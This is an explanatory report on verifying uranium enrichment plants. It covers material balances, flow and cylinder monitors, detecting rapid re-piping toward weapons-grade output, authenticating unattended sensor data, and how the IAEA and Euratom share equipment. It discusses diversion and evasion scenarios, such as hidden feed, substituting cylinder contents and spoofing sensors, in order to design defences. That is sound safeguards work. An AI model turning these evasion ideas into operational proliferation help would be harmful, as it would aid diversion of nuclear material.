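A plant with a capacity of 1,000 tSWU/year would take in 1,000 kilograms of feed in between six and seven hours. A surplus of 5 per cent, or 50 kilograms, is far larger than the weighing error, but it could have an innocent explanation. By Whitaker's figures, a plant of that size holds about 500 kilograms of uranium as gas, and estimates of the material in process are uncertain by about 10 per cent, which is as much as the surplus. The operator could also release 50 kilograms without any hidden feed by reducing the pressure in the pipes, but ten such surpluses in a row would empty the plant in less than three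 days. Repeated balances therefore reveal hidden feed that a single balance might miss.

Over a year, measurement error matters more. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) used the IAEA's expected uncertainty of 0.2 per cent for an operator's balance to calculate a standard deviation of 13 kilograms of U-235 for a 500 tSWU/year plant, 79 kilograms for a 3,000 tSWU/year plant and 236 kilograms for a 9,000 tSWU/year plant.

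In a 3,000-tonne plant that makes 5 per cent product and leaves 0.34 per cent tails, an operator would need 18.8 tonnes of hidden natural uranium to obtain 75 kilograms of U-235 in product. Even if inspectors weighed and analysed all the outputs, the surplus would be 134 kilograms of U-235, or 1.7 standard deviations. An alarm set at three standard deviations to avoid frequent false accusations would probably not go off.

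Garner and Whitaker calculated a far smaller annual uncertainty for their 4,000-tonne plant, 2.27 kilograms of U-235. But their figure covers only weighing errors. It is so small because they treated each error as independent, and independent errors mostly cancel over some 4,300 weighings. Errors with a common cause would not cancel. If the load cells at all the feed stations read 0.05 per cent low, that alone would shift the balance by about 22 kilograms of U-235.

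They suggest balancing each unit of a large plant separately, or balancing more often. A 500 tSWU/year unit has a much smaller uncertainty than the whole plant, so inspectors could more easily spot a diversion confined to it. An operator could respond by spreading the diversion across all the units.

### Simulated diversions

A continuous balance could also show that an operator was misusing the cascades, even if no uranium was missing. In *The Real Time Mass Evaluation System*, Delbeke, Howell and colleagues (2008) simulated an operator who throttles the feed to make the product more enriched than declared, which requires no new pipes. The two sections of each cascade, one enriching the gas and the other stripping U-235 from the tails, adjust to the lower flow at different speeds, so the outputs temporarily do not match the feed.

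Their system calculates the change in weight at all the feed, product and tails stations at each time step and keeps a running total of the imbalance. They modelled a hall of eight cascades with 150 centrifuges each and reduced the feed to 90, 50 and 10 per cent of its normal rate. The running total moved away from zero and later recovered. If an operator removes material slowly over a long period, the total does not recover. Inspectors could therefore distinguish a feed disturbance from slow removal and identify the product cylinders that were filling during the disturbance.

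The signal was clear without noise. Delbeke and colleagues then added typical load-cell noise, but they were unsure whether the size of the errors mattered in practice. Their simulated hall took in only about 14 kilograms of UF6 a day, not much more than the uncertainty in weighing one large cylinder, so it is hard to tell how well the method would work in a commercial plant. They said they needed real plant data to validate the method.

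*Safeguard Analysis of Material Flows in a Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant* (Cleary, Carchon and van der Meer, 2009) also simulated a continuous weighing system. The system detected both of the diversions tried, but there was no experimental verification. *Load cell monitoring in Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Carchon, Dechamp and colleagues, 2010) argued that continuous weights could help detect every kind of diversion from these plants, and listed relations between inspectors and operators as one of the practical problems. According to *New Measures to Safeguard Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Oak Ridge later built a mock feed and withdrawal system and used it to record normal operation and diversions, which provided physical data, though not from a working plant.

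### Measuring flow in the pipe

Inspectors would depend less on the operator's load cells if they could measure the flow themselves. The mass of gas passing each second is its density times its speed times the cross-sectional area of the pipe. OLEM already estimates density, so inspectors would still need to measure speed.

Oak Ridge built a monitor that does this with neutrons, to check that Russia was blending its weapons uranium down into reactor fuel. A shutter opens and lets neutrons into the pipe, where they split some U-235 nuclei. The radioactive fragments move with the gas, and a detector downstream picks up their radiation. The delay gives the speed of the gas, and the strength of the radiation gives the concentration of U-235.

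*Calibration Measurements Using the ORNL Fissile Mass Flow Monitor* (March-Leuba, Uckan and colleagues, 1998) describes a test of the monitor at the Paducah enrichment plant in Kentucky, which used gaseous diffusion, an older process. The pulse took about six seconds to reach a detector three metres from the source, so the gas was moving at about half a metre a second. A detector one metre away gave nearly the same speed. The monitor responded correctly when the team closed and reopened a valve, and it was accurate to within 25 per cent, as the agreement with Russia required. The lowest pressure in the test was about 78 Torr, higher than in a typical centrifuge header.

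A flow meter with an error of 25 per cent would be useless for finding 50 kilograms of hidden feed in 1,000, but it could show that the flow had stopped. Even the IAEA's specification for a flow monitor, which Boyer and colleagues reproduce, allowed random errors of 10 to 20 per cent. Boyer and colleagues called an unobtrusive online meter "an elusive technical goal".

Later designs use heat, since flowing gas carries heat away from a warm pipe at a rate that depends on the mass flow. Conventional thermal meters put a hot wire in the gas. *Unattended Mass Flow Meter for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Khodak, 2017) proposes a version without the wire. *Noninvasive Mass Flow Meter for UF6 Gas* (Lark and Cattaneo) demonstrates one that heats a strip on the outside of the pipe.

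*Fissile Flow and Enrichment Monitor for GCEP Advanced Safeguards Application* describes how Oak Ridge also tried to infer flow from the electricity that the plant's pumps use. This avoids opening the pipe, but the pumps belong to the operator. Measuring the pressure drop across a narrow restriction in the pipe may be simplest, but installing the restriction means opening the pipe, which operators are unlikely to allow.

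### Weighing and assaying whole cylinders

Even perfect readings from pipes and stations would not show whether a filled cylinder still held the same uranium when it left the plant. The IAEA's idea for checking this is an unattended cylinder verification station. The operator would set each cylinder on a cradle for a few minutes while the agency's instruments identified it, weighed it and measured its U-235.

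Hand-held detectors measure less than one per cent of a cylinder's contents, because the uranium absorbs the 186 keV gamma rays from deeper inside. Neutrons escape more easily. In enriched UF6, most of them come from fluorine struck by alpha particles from U-234, a rare isotope. Since centrifuges enrich U-234 along with U-235, the neutron count indicates the total mass of U-235 if inspectors know the ratio between the isotopes. Reprocessed uranium can have a different ratio.

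*Viability Study for an Unattended UF6 Cylinder Verification Station* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2016) reports an eight-month test of a prototype at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina. The team compared two instruments, one that counted neutrons directly and one that combined the 186 keV signal with gamma rays produced by neutrons. They analysed 229 measurements of typical product-size cylinders. For cylinders from a single enrichment plant, both instruments measured U-235 mass with a relative standard deviation of 2.1 to 3.0 per cent, within the IAEA's 3 per cent target. Across all suppliers, the deviation rose to about 7.5 per cent, so each plant would need its own calibration.

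The station's load cells failed, though its detectors did not. The team therefore used the operator's declared uranium mass for the methods that needed total uranium mass to calculate enrichment. Those results are less independent than they would have been with working load cells.

Repeated measurements were much more consistent. Over 18 measurements of four cylinders, the neutron count varied by less than 0.2 per cent, so inspectors could use it as a fingerprint to check whether the contents had changed. In computer models, a single measurement with the better instrument had at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting that someone had replaced 8 per cent of the contents with depleted uranium. Comparing it with an earlier fingerprint could reveal substitutions below about 0.5 per cent.

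A product cylinder at 4 per cent enrichment contains about 62 kilograms of U-235. An operator who replaced only 2 per cent of each cylinder's contents would need about sixty cylinders, roughly a month's output from a 4,000 tSWU/year plant, to collect 75 kilograms of U-235. One-off measurements would usually miss each substitution, but a fingerprint that inspectors had taken beforehand would reveal it.

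*Gamma-Ray Enrichment Analysis of Field-Trial Data from an Unattended Cylinder Verification Station* (McDonald, Zalavadia and colleagues, 2022) describes a second trial in 2019 that measured 268 cylinders, from depleted uranium to uranium enriched to 4.95 per cent. The team lost its final trial in 2020, but *Longstanding Nuclear Safeguards Project Wraps up with a System Sendoff* (Brim, 2021) reported plans to ship the prototype to Vienna for more testing. The system that the United States handed over to the IAEA in the year to June 2025 has the same purpose.

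### How quickly inspectors would need to know

Annual balances and cylinder checks help against slow diversion, but they would come too late if an operator rebuilt part of a plant to make weapons-grade uranium. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculated how quickly this could happen. They expressed output in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the amount of material that safeguards treat as enough for a possible bomb, here 26.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 94 per cent.

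The reference plant has a capacity of 4,000 tSWU/year, divided into eight units of ten cascades. The operator re-pipes one 500 tSWU/year unit and leaves the other seven making 5 per cent uranium. In the altered unit, nine cascades raise that uranium to 33.6 per cent, and the tenth raises their output to 94 per cent. The cascades are the wrong shape for this and lose a lot of U-235 in their tails, but the operator does not have to rebuild them internally.

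For the changeover, the operator would have to install the new pipes and let the cascades settle, which Goldston and colleagues thought might take only days. The plant could then produce 12 significant quantities a month for as long as it had natural feed, or 17 a month with ten days' stored output of 5 per cent uranium from the other seven units. The researchers stress that their scenarios give only a qualitative sense of the problem. Even if the true rate were a quarter of the higher estimate, the plant would produce about four significant quantities between monthly visits.

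Inspectors would therefore need to detect the re-piping itself, or the first few days of production. In the scenario, normal flow through at least one unit's headers has to stop, so a continuous balance of each unit would reveal the change. OLEM alone might miss it, because the weapons uranium would go into new cylinders without passing its detector. The balance relies on load cells that the IAEA does not fully control, so Goldston and colleagues recommend adding a flow meter under IAEA seal next to each OLEM, and even a crude one could be enough.

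But an operator could evade all of these instruments by saying the unit was closed for maintenance. Goldston and colleagues suggest further checks, including electronic seals on sampling ports, lasers that detect the hydrogen fluoride released when someone cuts a pipe, and cameras that report changes without transmitting images. To protect the operator's data, each instrument might send only its state of health and whether it needed human attention, perhaps every six hours. An alarm could lead to an unannounced inspection of the cascade hall at two hours' notice.

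False alarms would quickly make this unworkable. The plant's 24 enrichment monitors alone would send about 35,000 reports a year, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean 35 unnecessary alarms. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated misuse in more detail and again found timely detection difficult, though unattended instruments with remote monitoring could speed it up. They suggest matching the measures to each plant and to the ways its State might try to obtain weapons material. Goldston still called verification "very difficult" in *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?* (2025), which proposes combining monitoring with limits on enrichment, adapted from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

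## How do inspectors know that an unattended reading is authentic?

Monitors and load cells run for most of the year with no inspector present, so their readings are useful only if inspectors can rule out tampering. Designers of this equipment plan for a plant operator who wants to cheat and has a government's help.

*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the adversary that designers should assume. It knows everything about the monitoring system except the passwords and secret keys, and it can probably get a copy of the instrument to practise on. It has a State's computing power, expert cryptographers and perhaps knowledge of unpublished software flaws. If it damages a housing while breaking in, it can make an exact counterfeit. It has plenty of time in the building and free access to every cable outside a sealed enclosure. It also controls the surroundings,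 so it can place shielding or a radiation source near a detector.

Few operators are likely to resemble this. But people often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's data or equipment, and Tolk and Zendel write that without adequate protection the only valid answer is "I don't know". Protection also benefits honest operators, because errors in unprotected data could bring a legitimate plant under suspicion of diversion, as Tolk, Merkle and Aparo point out in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (2008).

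Specialists use "authentication" in several ways. Equipment authentication assures inspectors that an instrument is the genuine one, works as designed and shows no sign of tampering. Data authentication uses cryptography to assure them that data came from a given sensor at a given time and that nobody has altered the data since. Inspectors also need to know that the sensor was measuring the real process, which neither kind of authentication can prove.

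### Sealing the instrument

A tamper-indicating enclosure is a housing that shows visible or recorded evidence if someone opens or penetrates it. It only has to make sure that inspectors find out about a breach, because trying to keep out a State with months to work would be hopeless. An ordinary locked cabinet is not good enough for this. According to Tolk and colleagues, the sealed boundary has to contain the sensors, any cable that carries raw data, the electronics that process unsigned data, and the stored keys.

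An adversary who can counterfeit housings could break one open and replace it with a fake, so inspectors need something on the housing that nobody can copy. One solution is a tag of reflective particles set at random in clear plastic. Inspectors photograph the pattern before installation and check it against the photograph on later visits.

These checks are laborious. Tolk and colleagues call for a plan of systematic and random inspections covering every tamper-indicating surface. Plant staff have to escort an inspector to the equipment each time, and they have to put up scaffolding to reach some surfaces. Designers therefore try to keep the sealed area small. They can also build in electronics that detect and record intrusions. With several layers of such detection, inspectors may need to examine the surfaces only when something looks wrong.

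The designers of one plant put long cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitised their signals, and the builders did not enclose the cables in tamper-indicating conduit. The plant had to fit several hundred metres of conduit after construction. Installers can pull a cable through only a limited length of conduit, so the plant also needed sealed junction boxes, which inspectors had to check too. Most of this would have been unnecessary if the electronics had been close to the sensors.

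An adversary could also alter the instrument when it is not running, such as during shipping, storage or installation. The IAEA therefore keeps it in a tamper-indicating enclosure whenever an unauthorised person might have access to it.

### Signing a reading

Suppose a gamma-ray monitor on a product pipe records a spectrum every ten minutes. A light sensor converts the flashes in the detector's crystal into electrical pulses, and the electronics convert the height of each pulse into a number. Before that last step, the reading is a voltage on a wire, which cryptography cannot protect. Someone who reached the wire could add or remove pulses, and the instrument would process the false signal as if it were real.

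After ten minutes the instrument has a table of counts. It adds its own identity, the time and a serial number, and then calculates a digital signature for the whole record.

The calculation starts with a hash function, which reduces a record of any length to a short number, its fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the record produces a completely different fingerprint. The instrument then combines the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number stored only in the instrument, to produce the signature. Inspectors check the signature with a matching public key. The public key can't be used to create signatures, so it does no harm if the operator has it too.

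RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, is simple enough to try with small numbers. Let the instrument's private key be 7, and let the public key be the pair 3 and 33. If the fingerprint of a reading is 4, the instrument raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The signature is 16. An inspector raises it to the third power and again keeps the remainder:

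16³ mod 33 = 4

This matches the fingerprint that the inspector calculates from the reading. If someone had altered the reading so that its fingerprint was 5, the numbers would not match. To sign the altered reading, the forger would need the private key. That key is easy to find here, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use those factors to work out the 7. Real RSA keys have more than 600 digits, and no published method can factor them in practice.

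The instrument has to sign the data before an adversary can alter them. If the data pass through an unsealed computer before they are signed, someone could change 5.0 to 4.5, and the false value would then carry a valid signature. Tolk and colleagues therefore recommend signing as close to the sensor as possible. Cables beyond that point don't need protection against forgery, because any change to the signed data would invalidate the signature.

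A valid signature does not show that a reading is recent, so an operator could record a week of ordinary readings and send them again while doing something else. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) explains that a counter or time value inside the signed record prevents this, because an old record would carry an old value. Gaps in the numbering also reveal deleted records. A time value is reliable only if the clock is, so the clock has to be inside the sealed boundary or at a trusted service elsewhere.

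### From the instrument to the inspector

Signing does not hide a record's contents, so the instrument also encrypts any data that the inspectorate does not want to share. Tolk and Zendel say that inspectors should treat any unencrypted data that leaves the enclosure as shared with the operator.

This matters because every instrument has small errors, and an operator who could see them could exploit them. If the agency's instrument overestimated the U-235 in a cylinder by 1 per cent, the operator could declare the higher figure and hold back the difference elsewhere in the plant. At 62 kilograms of U-235 per cylinder, about 120 cylinders would hide the loss of 75 kilograms. The IAEA adds that an operator with a long run of data might be able to predict an instrument's future errors, so some readings need to stay secret until its next calibration.

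Information about the equipment can be sensitive too. An operator who learned that a backup battery had failed would know that the instrument was vulnerable to a power cut. When a motion sensor triggers a camera, the operator could learn the sensor's sensitivity by watching for the trigger signal, so Tolk and Zendel want designers to disguise that signal. Encryption alone doesn't conceal that a message was sent, but an instrument can pad its messages so that their size and timing reveal less.

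Once the records are signed and encrypted, the inspectorate can leave them in places it does not trust. In at least one installation, according to Tolk and colleagues, the data travelled over the host country's network and stayed on its computers. The operator could still delete or delay the records, but could not read or forge them. The IAEA sends data to Vienna through virtual private networks, which encrypt traffic across the public internet.

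When the data arrive, software checks the signatures. IAEA technical staff then do a technical review of the instrument's state of health, including its temperature, battery level and any sign of tampering. In a separate safeguards review, inspectors evaluate the measurements and compare them with the operator's declarations. In 2011 the IAEA described daily technical reviews for remotely monitored systems, with possible delays of up to three working days, and safeguards reviews weeks apart.

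That schedule is fast enough to detect slow diversion of low-enriched uranium. Even with authentic data, though, it is too slow for the rapid conversion that Goldston and colleagues modelled. Three working days can become five days over a weekend, and by their lower estimate a converted plant would produce about two significant quantities of weapons uranium in that time.

### When the sensor is misled

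A signature also doesn't prove that a reading matches what was in front of the sensor. If the operator's pressure gauge read far too high, OLEM could calculate an enrichment of 4.5 per cent for gas that was really at 20 per cent. The result would still carry a valid signature from a genuine instrument with intact seals.

Tolk and Zendel assume that an adversary can use shielding and quite sophisticated radiation sources to influence a measurement. Better cryptography would not prevent this, because the adversary does not tamper with the data.

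Inspectors can instead extend their control beyond the instrument by sealing the detector to the pipe so that nobody can move it and watching the area with cameras. They can also check that the pipe runs where the plant's drawings show, because a monitor on a header pipe is of little use if the operator has built a second pipe around it. The IAEA describes seals and surveillance partly as ways to confirm that nuclear material follows its expected route and passes the correct measurement points.

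Comparing independent measurements is probably the strongest check. To hide a false pressure reading, an operator would also have to falsify the cylinder weights and keep the feed and tails consistent with them for months. Even readings that the inspectorate does not trust can help, and Tolk and Zendel allow inspectors to use data from ordinary operator equipment as additional information to check consistency. But if the gauge and the load cells both send their signals through the operator's control system, one person might be able to falsify both, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

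The gamma-ray spectrum can also reveal a radioactive source planted near the detector. Because inspectors can visit unannounced, an operator faking a reading would have to be ready at any time for one to bring a separate instrument or ask for a gas sample.

### RAINSTORM and RADAR

The IAEA began remote monitoring in 1997 and built up a large and varied network of instruments. In 2012 it began to define common requirements for them, called RAINSTORM (Real-time And INtegrated STream-Oriented Remote Monitoring). It published the requirements in 2013, and they apply to all new safeguards instruments capable of remote monitoring. *Evolution of RAINSTORM* (Brunhuber and Morgan, 2014) describes the two main parts.

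The first is a common way to collect data from instruments over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use to request pages. HTTP lets the collecting computer request part of a file, so after a broken connection it can fetch only what is missing.

RAINSTORM also replaces shared secret keys with pairs of private and public keys. When an instrument and an inspector share one key, a thief who obtains it at either end can forge readings. With a key pair, only the private key can create signatures, and it is kept at the instrument, protected by a separate device called the Universal Instrument Token. The token stores the private key and performs the calculations that need it, which also reduces the load on the instrument's processor.

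OLEM was already among the RAINSTORM-compliant instruments in 2014, along with an electronic seal system and a laser system for checking containers. RAINSTORM protects OLEM's readings all the way to Vienna, but it does not provide OLEM with its own pressure gauge.

Euratom's system, RADAR (Remote Acquisition of Data and Review), mainly collects and interprets data from many kinds of sensor. Swinhoe, Schwalbach and colleagues describe how Euratom staff assemble a system for each plant from standard commercial equipment and their own software modules. Because the staff build the software, they can respond quickly when an operator changes something. The systems can transmit their state of health remotely, as well as measurements if the operator agrees. Finch and colleagues list a companion package for inspectors called CRISP, the Central RADAR Inspection Support Package.

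### Copying an operator's signal

Both inspectorates often need data from instruments that belong to the plant. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear security, developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) for this purpose with Euratom and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. EDAS is a small box that sits on the cable between an operator's instrument and the operator's computer. It copies the signal, timestamps, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to an inspector's computer.

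The operator's signal runs straight through the EDAS box. An electrical barrier allows data to pass only towards the inspector, as in a data diode, so nobody can use the box to interfere with the plant. *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, lists what each side required. Operators wanted the signal to continue if the box failed, and the right to bypass the box at any time and for any reason. Inspectors wanted an exact and complete copy of the signal that they could authenticate, keep confidential and interpret.

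Sandia tested the prototypes with software that imitated an instrument and a control computer. The software sent data in bursts and continuously, at 300 to 115,200 bits a second, and compared the copy with the original byte by byte. The team repeated the transmissions with the box removed and with its power off, and tried to send data back onto the operator's line. Other tests ran for weeks or months. The Joint Research Centre was responsible for testing electrical safety, including short circuits, moisture and voltage surges, and for trying the box with a barcode reader and scale similar to those in the planned field trial. Euratom was to confirm Sandia's results and test the connection to RADAR.

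The prototypes passed all the tests after the team fixed several software bugs. The one remaining problem was that the box could, in theory, occasionally misread a bit, because its clock and the clock in the operator's equipment drift apart slightly. Such an error would hardly matter in the last digit of a weight, but it could turn a P in a barcode into a Q. The team tried for months to produce the error and never did. Some communication standards correct such errors by having the receiver ask for the data again, but EDAS cannot do that without interfering with the operator's line, so the operators' demand for non-interference conflicts slightly with the inspectors' demand for a perfect copy.

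The field trial ran from March to November 2015 at the Westinghouse fuel factory at Springfields in England. The team put one box on a barcode scanner and another on a scale at the portal where UF6 cylinders enter and leave. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report 698 barcode events and 663 weighings in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*. Both boxes copied all the data correctly, judging by the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

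This is strong evidence that EDAS copies data reliably in a working factory, but it does not show that the weights were right, because the team compared the copies with records from the same operator. The scale sent its weight continuously to a weighing terminal, and the team and the operator had agreed to connect EDAS to the terminal's output. A false calibration in the terminal would therefore have altered the weight before EDAS signed it. EDAS also received a weight only when the plant's own system requested one.

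The copied data also need context, because a single weighing doesn't show whether a cylinder is arriving or leaving, or whether it is full. By tracking repeated barcodes over time, an inspector can work out net weights, how long each cylinder stays, and how much UF6 the factory processes. Operators may consider some of these inferences sensitive, even if they don't object to sharing any single reading. There were also 35 more scans than weighings, and an inspector would want to know whether the difference came from harmless repeat scans or from cylinders that skipped the scale.

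*EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) lists security weaknesses that the trial exposed and the laboratory tests had not. The box lost the correct time whenever its power failed. It could not detect a disconnected cable, so if the operator had bypassed it, its data might have looked much like data from a quiet week at the portal. Its keys were not inside a tamper-indicating enclosure, so an adversary who opened the box might have copied them and signed false weights. The trial version would not have stopped the adversary that Tolk and Zendel describe.

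Sandia's redesigned box had a battery-backed clock that drifted by no more than about 13 seconds a month, and it could report a disconnected cable or a signal on a wire that should carry none. If it detected physical tampering or an abnormal voltage or temperature, it would destroy its keys within about 50 millionths of a second. The components cost roughly $370 per box for a batch of ten, so hardware is unlikely to be the main expense.

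In December 2016 Sandia was still testing the new version of EDAS and talking to possible manufacturers. *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas 2016) says that EDAS should complement independent safeguards instruments, not replace them. That seems right, because although EDAS can prevent an operator from changing a reading after the box has copied it, the reading is still operator data.

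### Reviews, updates and new keys

Before the IAEA authorises any equipment, an outside party or the agency's own experts review the design for vulnerabilities. Tolk and colleagues say that these reviews assume the operator has the host State's support. Reviewers try to find flaws before installation, when correcting them is still cheap. Every system must also have a recovery plan for re-establishing its authenticity after a suspected breach.

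A later software change could undo these protections, because whoever controls the software controls what the instrument signs. The IAEA therefore authenticates remote commands and restricts who can send them, usually by requiring both a physical token and a password. The agency must approve in advance any change a partner proposes to shared equipment, and will probably install it too. A large change may need a new vulnerability review.

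These controls can slow updates, which is itself a risk when the adversary may know about flaws that the software's makers have not yet fixed. If the operator agrees to remote access, the agency may be able to install a patch without waiting for a visit.

The IAEA's safeguards department, now headed by Aparo, Tolk's co-author in 2008, is relying more on remote data. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine remote transmission from light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Its 2026 priorities include expanding remote transmission and maintaining a secure and resilient computer system. The agency also wants outside support to help it keep producing safeguards conclusions after a massive cyber-attack. As more data go to Vienna, an attack there could do more damage. If the agency keeps the original signatures, it can detect changes to its archive, but it still needs backups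 to recover deleted records.

Keys also become less secure over time, so the IAEA chooses their length according to how long the data need protection, following advice from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The EDAS box of 2016 used a 233-bit key with a type of elliptic curve that NIST deprecated in 2023. In 2024 NIST drafted a plan to retire all elliptic-curve and RSA signatures by 2035, because a large quantum computer could break them. Forged signatures will become a danger only when such a computer exists, but confidentiality is more urgent because someone could record an operator's encrypted production data today and decrypt them years later.

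## How do the IAEA, Euratom and plant operators share equipment and data?

Signatures and encryption let inspectors keep readings on computers they do not trust, but inspectorates, governments and operators still have to negotiate who owns the sensors, who may open the cabinet and who sees the data. In the European Union they have done so for decades, because two inspectorates work in the same plants.

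### Why Europe has two inspectorates

Euratom's safeguards date from 1958, twelve years before the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a European Commission lawyer, explains their origin in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). Western Europe was short of energy in the 1950s and wanted nuclear material from the United States, then the largest supplier. The US government insisted that its exports stay in civilian use and remain traceable, so the buyers needed a system to show this. The system also offered a way to prevent West Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

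Member States transferred their authority over safeguards to the European Commission. Its inspectors therefore deal directly with nuclear plant operators, under rules that no single government can change.

The 1970 treaty then required European States without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA verification. Euratom already inspected their plants, but other countries had little reason to rely on European governments' assurances about themselves. An agreement between those States, Euratom and the IAEA took effect in 1977 and committed the two inspectorates to cooperate and avoid unnecessary duplication.

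The IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2005), in force since 2004, also divides reporting between the States and Euratom. The States declare their nuclear research and their exports of specialised equipment, Euratom declares uranium mines and stocks of unrefined uranium, and both describe the buildings on nuclear sites. Euratom inspectors may accompany IAEA inspectors on visits under the protocol, as long as they cause no delay.

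### The 1992 partnership

The IAEA and Euratom found it difficult to avoid duplicating each other's work. At some plants Euratom inspectors did the work while IAEA inspectors watched, and at others the two formed joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 IAEA account by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes how much effort these arrangements took. In 1990 the inspectorates probably took more than 600 samples for their separate laboratories, when about half would have been enough. Each was also developing its own video surveillance system. One uranium fuel factory in Germany took up 450 person-days of IAEA inspection a year.

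In April 1992 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. Under its principle of "one job, one person", a single inspector from either side would do each task, with quality checks so that the other side could rely on the result. The inspectorates would also agree on common instruments and procedures, share laboratories, and use equipment in place of inspectors where they could. At one factory making fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, they planned to replace continuous inspection with four or five days of inspection a month.

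Blix told the IAEA's board that the agency could accept a genuine partnership with Euratom but could not delegate its work to Euratom. The agency had to see all the necessary information and draw its own conclusions. At power reactors, for example, Euratom inspectors could install and remove sealed surveillance units without anyone from the IAEA present, and a device on each unit showed where it had been. The two inspectorates then reviewed the results together in Luxembourg.

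IAEA inspection in the States covered by the partnership fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Two large plants had shut down in the meantime, so the partnership did not cause the whole reduction. The German fuel factory is better evidence, because inspection there fell from 450 person-days to 65. Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute such savings mainly to dropping joint teams and cutting inspection that the agency's own criteria did not require. Shared instruments also helped.

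### What Euratom's 2025 regulation requires

The partnership governs how the inspectorates work together. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out operators' duties. It replaced a 2005 regulation and took effect on 6 July 2025. An evaluation had found that the old rules were gradually becoming less effective as technology changed, according to the European Commission (2025).

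A company planning a new plant now has to send the Commission a preliminary description as soon as it has settled the main design options. A complete declaration must follow at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. If a later layout change would affect access to nuclear material, the operator must declare it at least 20 days before work starts. The early description lets inspectors ask for space, cable routes and connections before construction starts. The IAEA lists easier joint use of equipment among the benefits of early planning.

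Operators must also keep accounts of their nuclear material and report inventory changes every month, normally within 15 days of the month's end. Their measurement systems must meet current international standards or equivalent ones. Operators must give inspectors access to the original operating records, in electronic form if the plant keeps them that way. These records include calibration data and estimates of random and systematic errors, which inspectors need to judge the plant's own scales.

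A right to see records does not include a live feed from the instruments. The Commission can go further in the plant's particular safeguard provisions, a binding decision it adopts for each large installation after consulting the operator and the State. These provisions specify where the operator measures material, what seals and surveillance apply, and which equipment is essential to the plant. They can include other measures, but only by arrangement with the operator. The Commission reimburses agreed special services at cost and must make every effort to protect trade secrets.

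The new rules take effect in stages. VATESI's *Accession to the European Union treaty*, a list of legislation from Lithuania's nuclear regulator, gives 16 December 2025 as the start date for the new design questionnaires and 16 October 2028 for the new accounting forms. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission's 2005 guidelines for operators apply until the Commission updates them.

### Sharing an instrument with the party under inspection

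The IAEA and Euratom share equipment as partners, though each must reach its own conclusions. Sharing with an operator or its government is riskier because inspectors are supposed to be checking them.

Tolk and Zendel nevertheless call sharing the only viable way for the IAEA to meet its goals at increasingly automated plants. The equipment is expensive, and the agency has a legal duty to make full use of a State's own accounting system. A State's or operator's equipment may also provide data that inspectors could not get with their own. This is probably the best argument for sharing at an enrichment plant, where operators will not open a pipe for an IAEA pressure gauge. Sharing can also reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation and the burden on the operator.

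In return, operators can gain easier access to their own stores. Richir, Dechamp and colleagues (2015) describe a system for a plutonium store at Sellafield in England. Laser scanners detect people and vehicles entering, and a single unattended instrument identifies, weighs and measures each container. Once the system was in use, the operator would be able to enter the store without waiting for an inspector.

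Tolk and Zendel warn, however, that sharing may cast doubt on the independence of the agency's conclusions. Inspectors may struggle to authenticate the data, and the instrument becomes easier to defeat if the operator knows exactly how well it performs or can see its readings. The extra protection that shared equipment needs could also cost more than sharing saves.

The conditions for joint use are meant to limit these risks. The IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards must approve every joint-use arrangement. In addition to the review that any instrument needs before the agency authorises it, experts must analyse the system's vulnerabilities as the parties will use it, because a detector that is secure in an IAEA cabinet may be much less so when its readings also go to the operator's control room. According to Finch and colleagues, the IAEA, any regional inspectorate, the State's regulator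 and the operator must all join such an arrangement.

The equipment stays under IAEA seals or seals common to both parties, and the partner cannot access it unless the IAEA is present. If it breaks down at night, the operator may have to wait. The IAEA also controls every upgrade and software patch, and the parties should agree beforehand who will calibrate and maintain the equipment.

The agency also withholds its readings until the operator has declared its figures, so that the operator cannot adjust the declaration to exploit the instrument's errors. Some readings may stay secret permanently.

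Partners who run into these limits often ask why the agency does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that such trust would often let the partner alter the equipment or the data, and that only the IAEA's director general could authorise it. But they say the agency might in some cases use operator equipment that does not meet all the conditions, if additional measures can show that the data are authentic. The largest enrichment plant in the European Union now has a similar arrangement.

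### Georges Besse II

The French company Orano runs the Georges Besse II enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in southern France, using centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company. The plant reached full capacity in 2016. The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige France, as a nuclear-weapon state, to accept IAEA safeguards, but France has a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. The plant has been designated for IAEA inspection since 2009.

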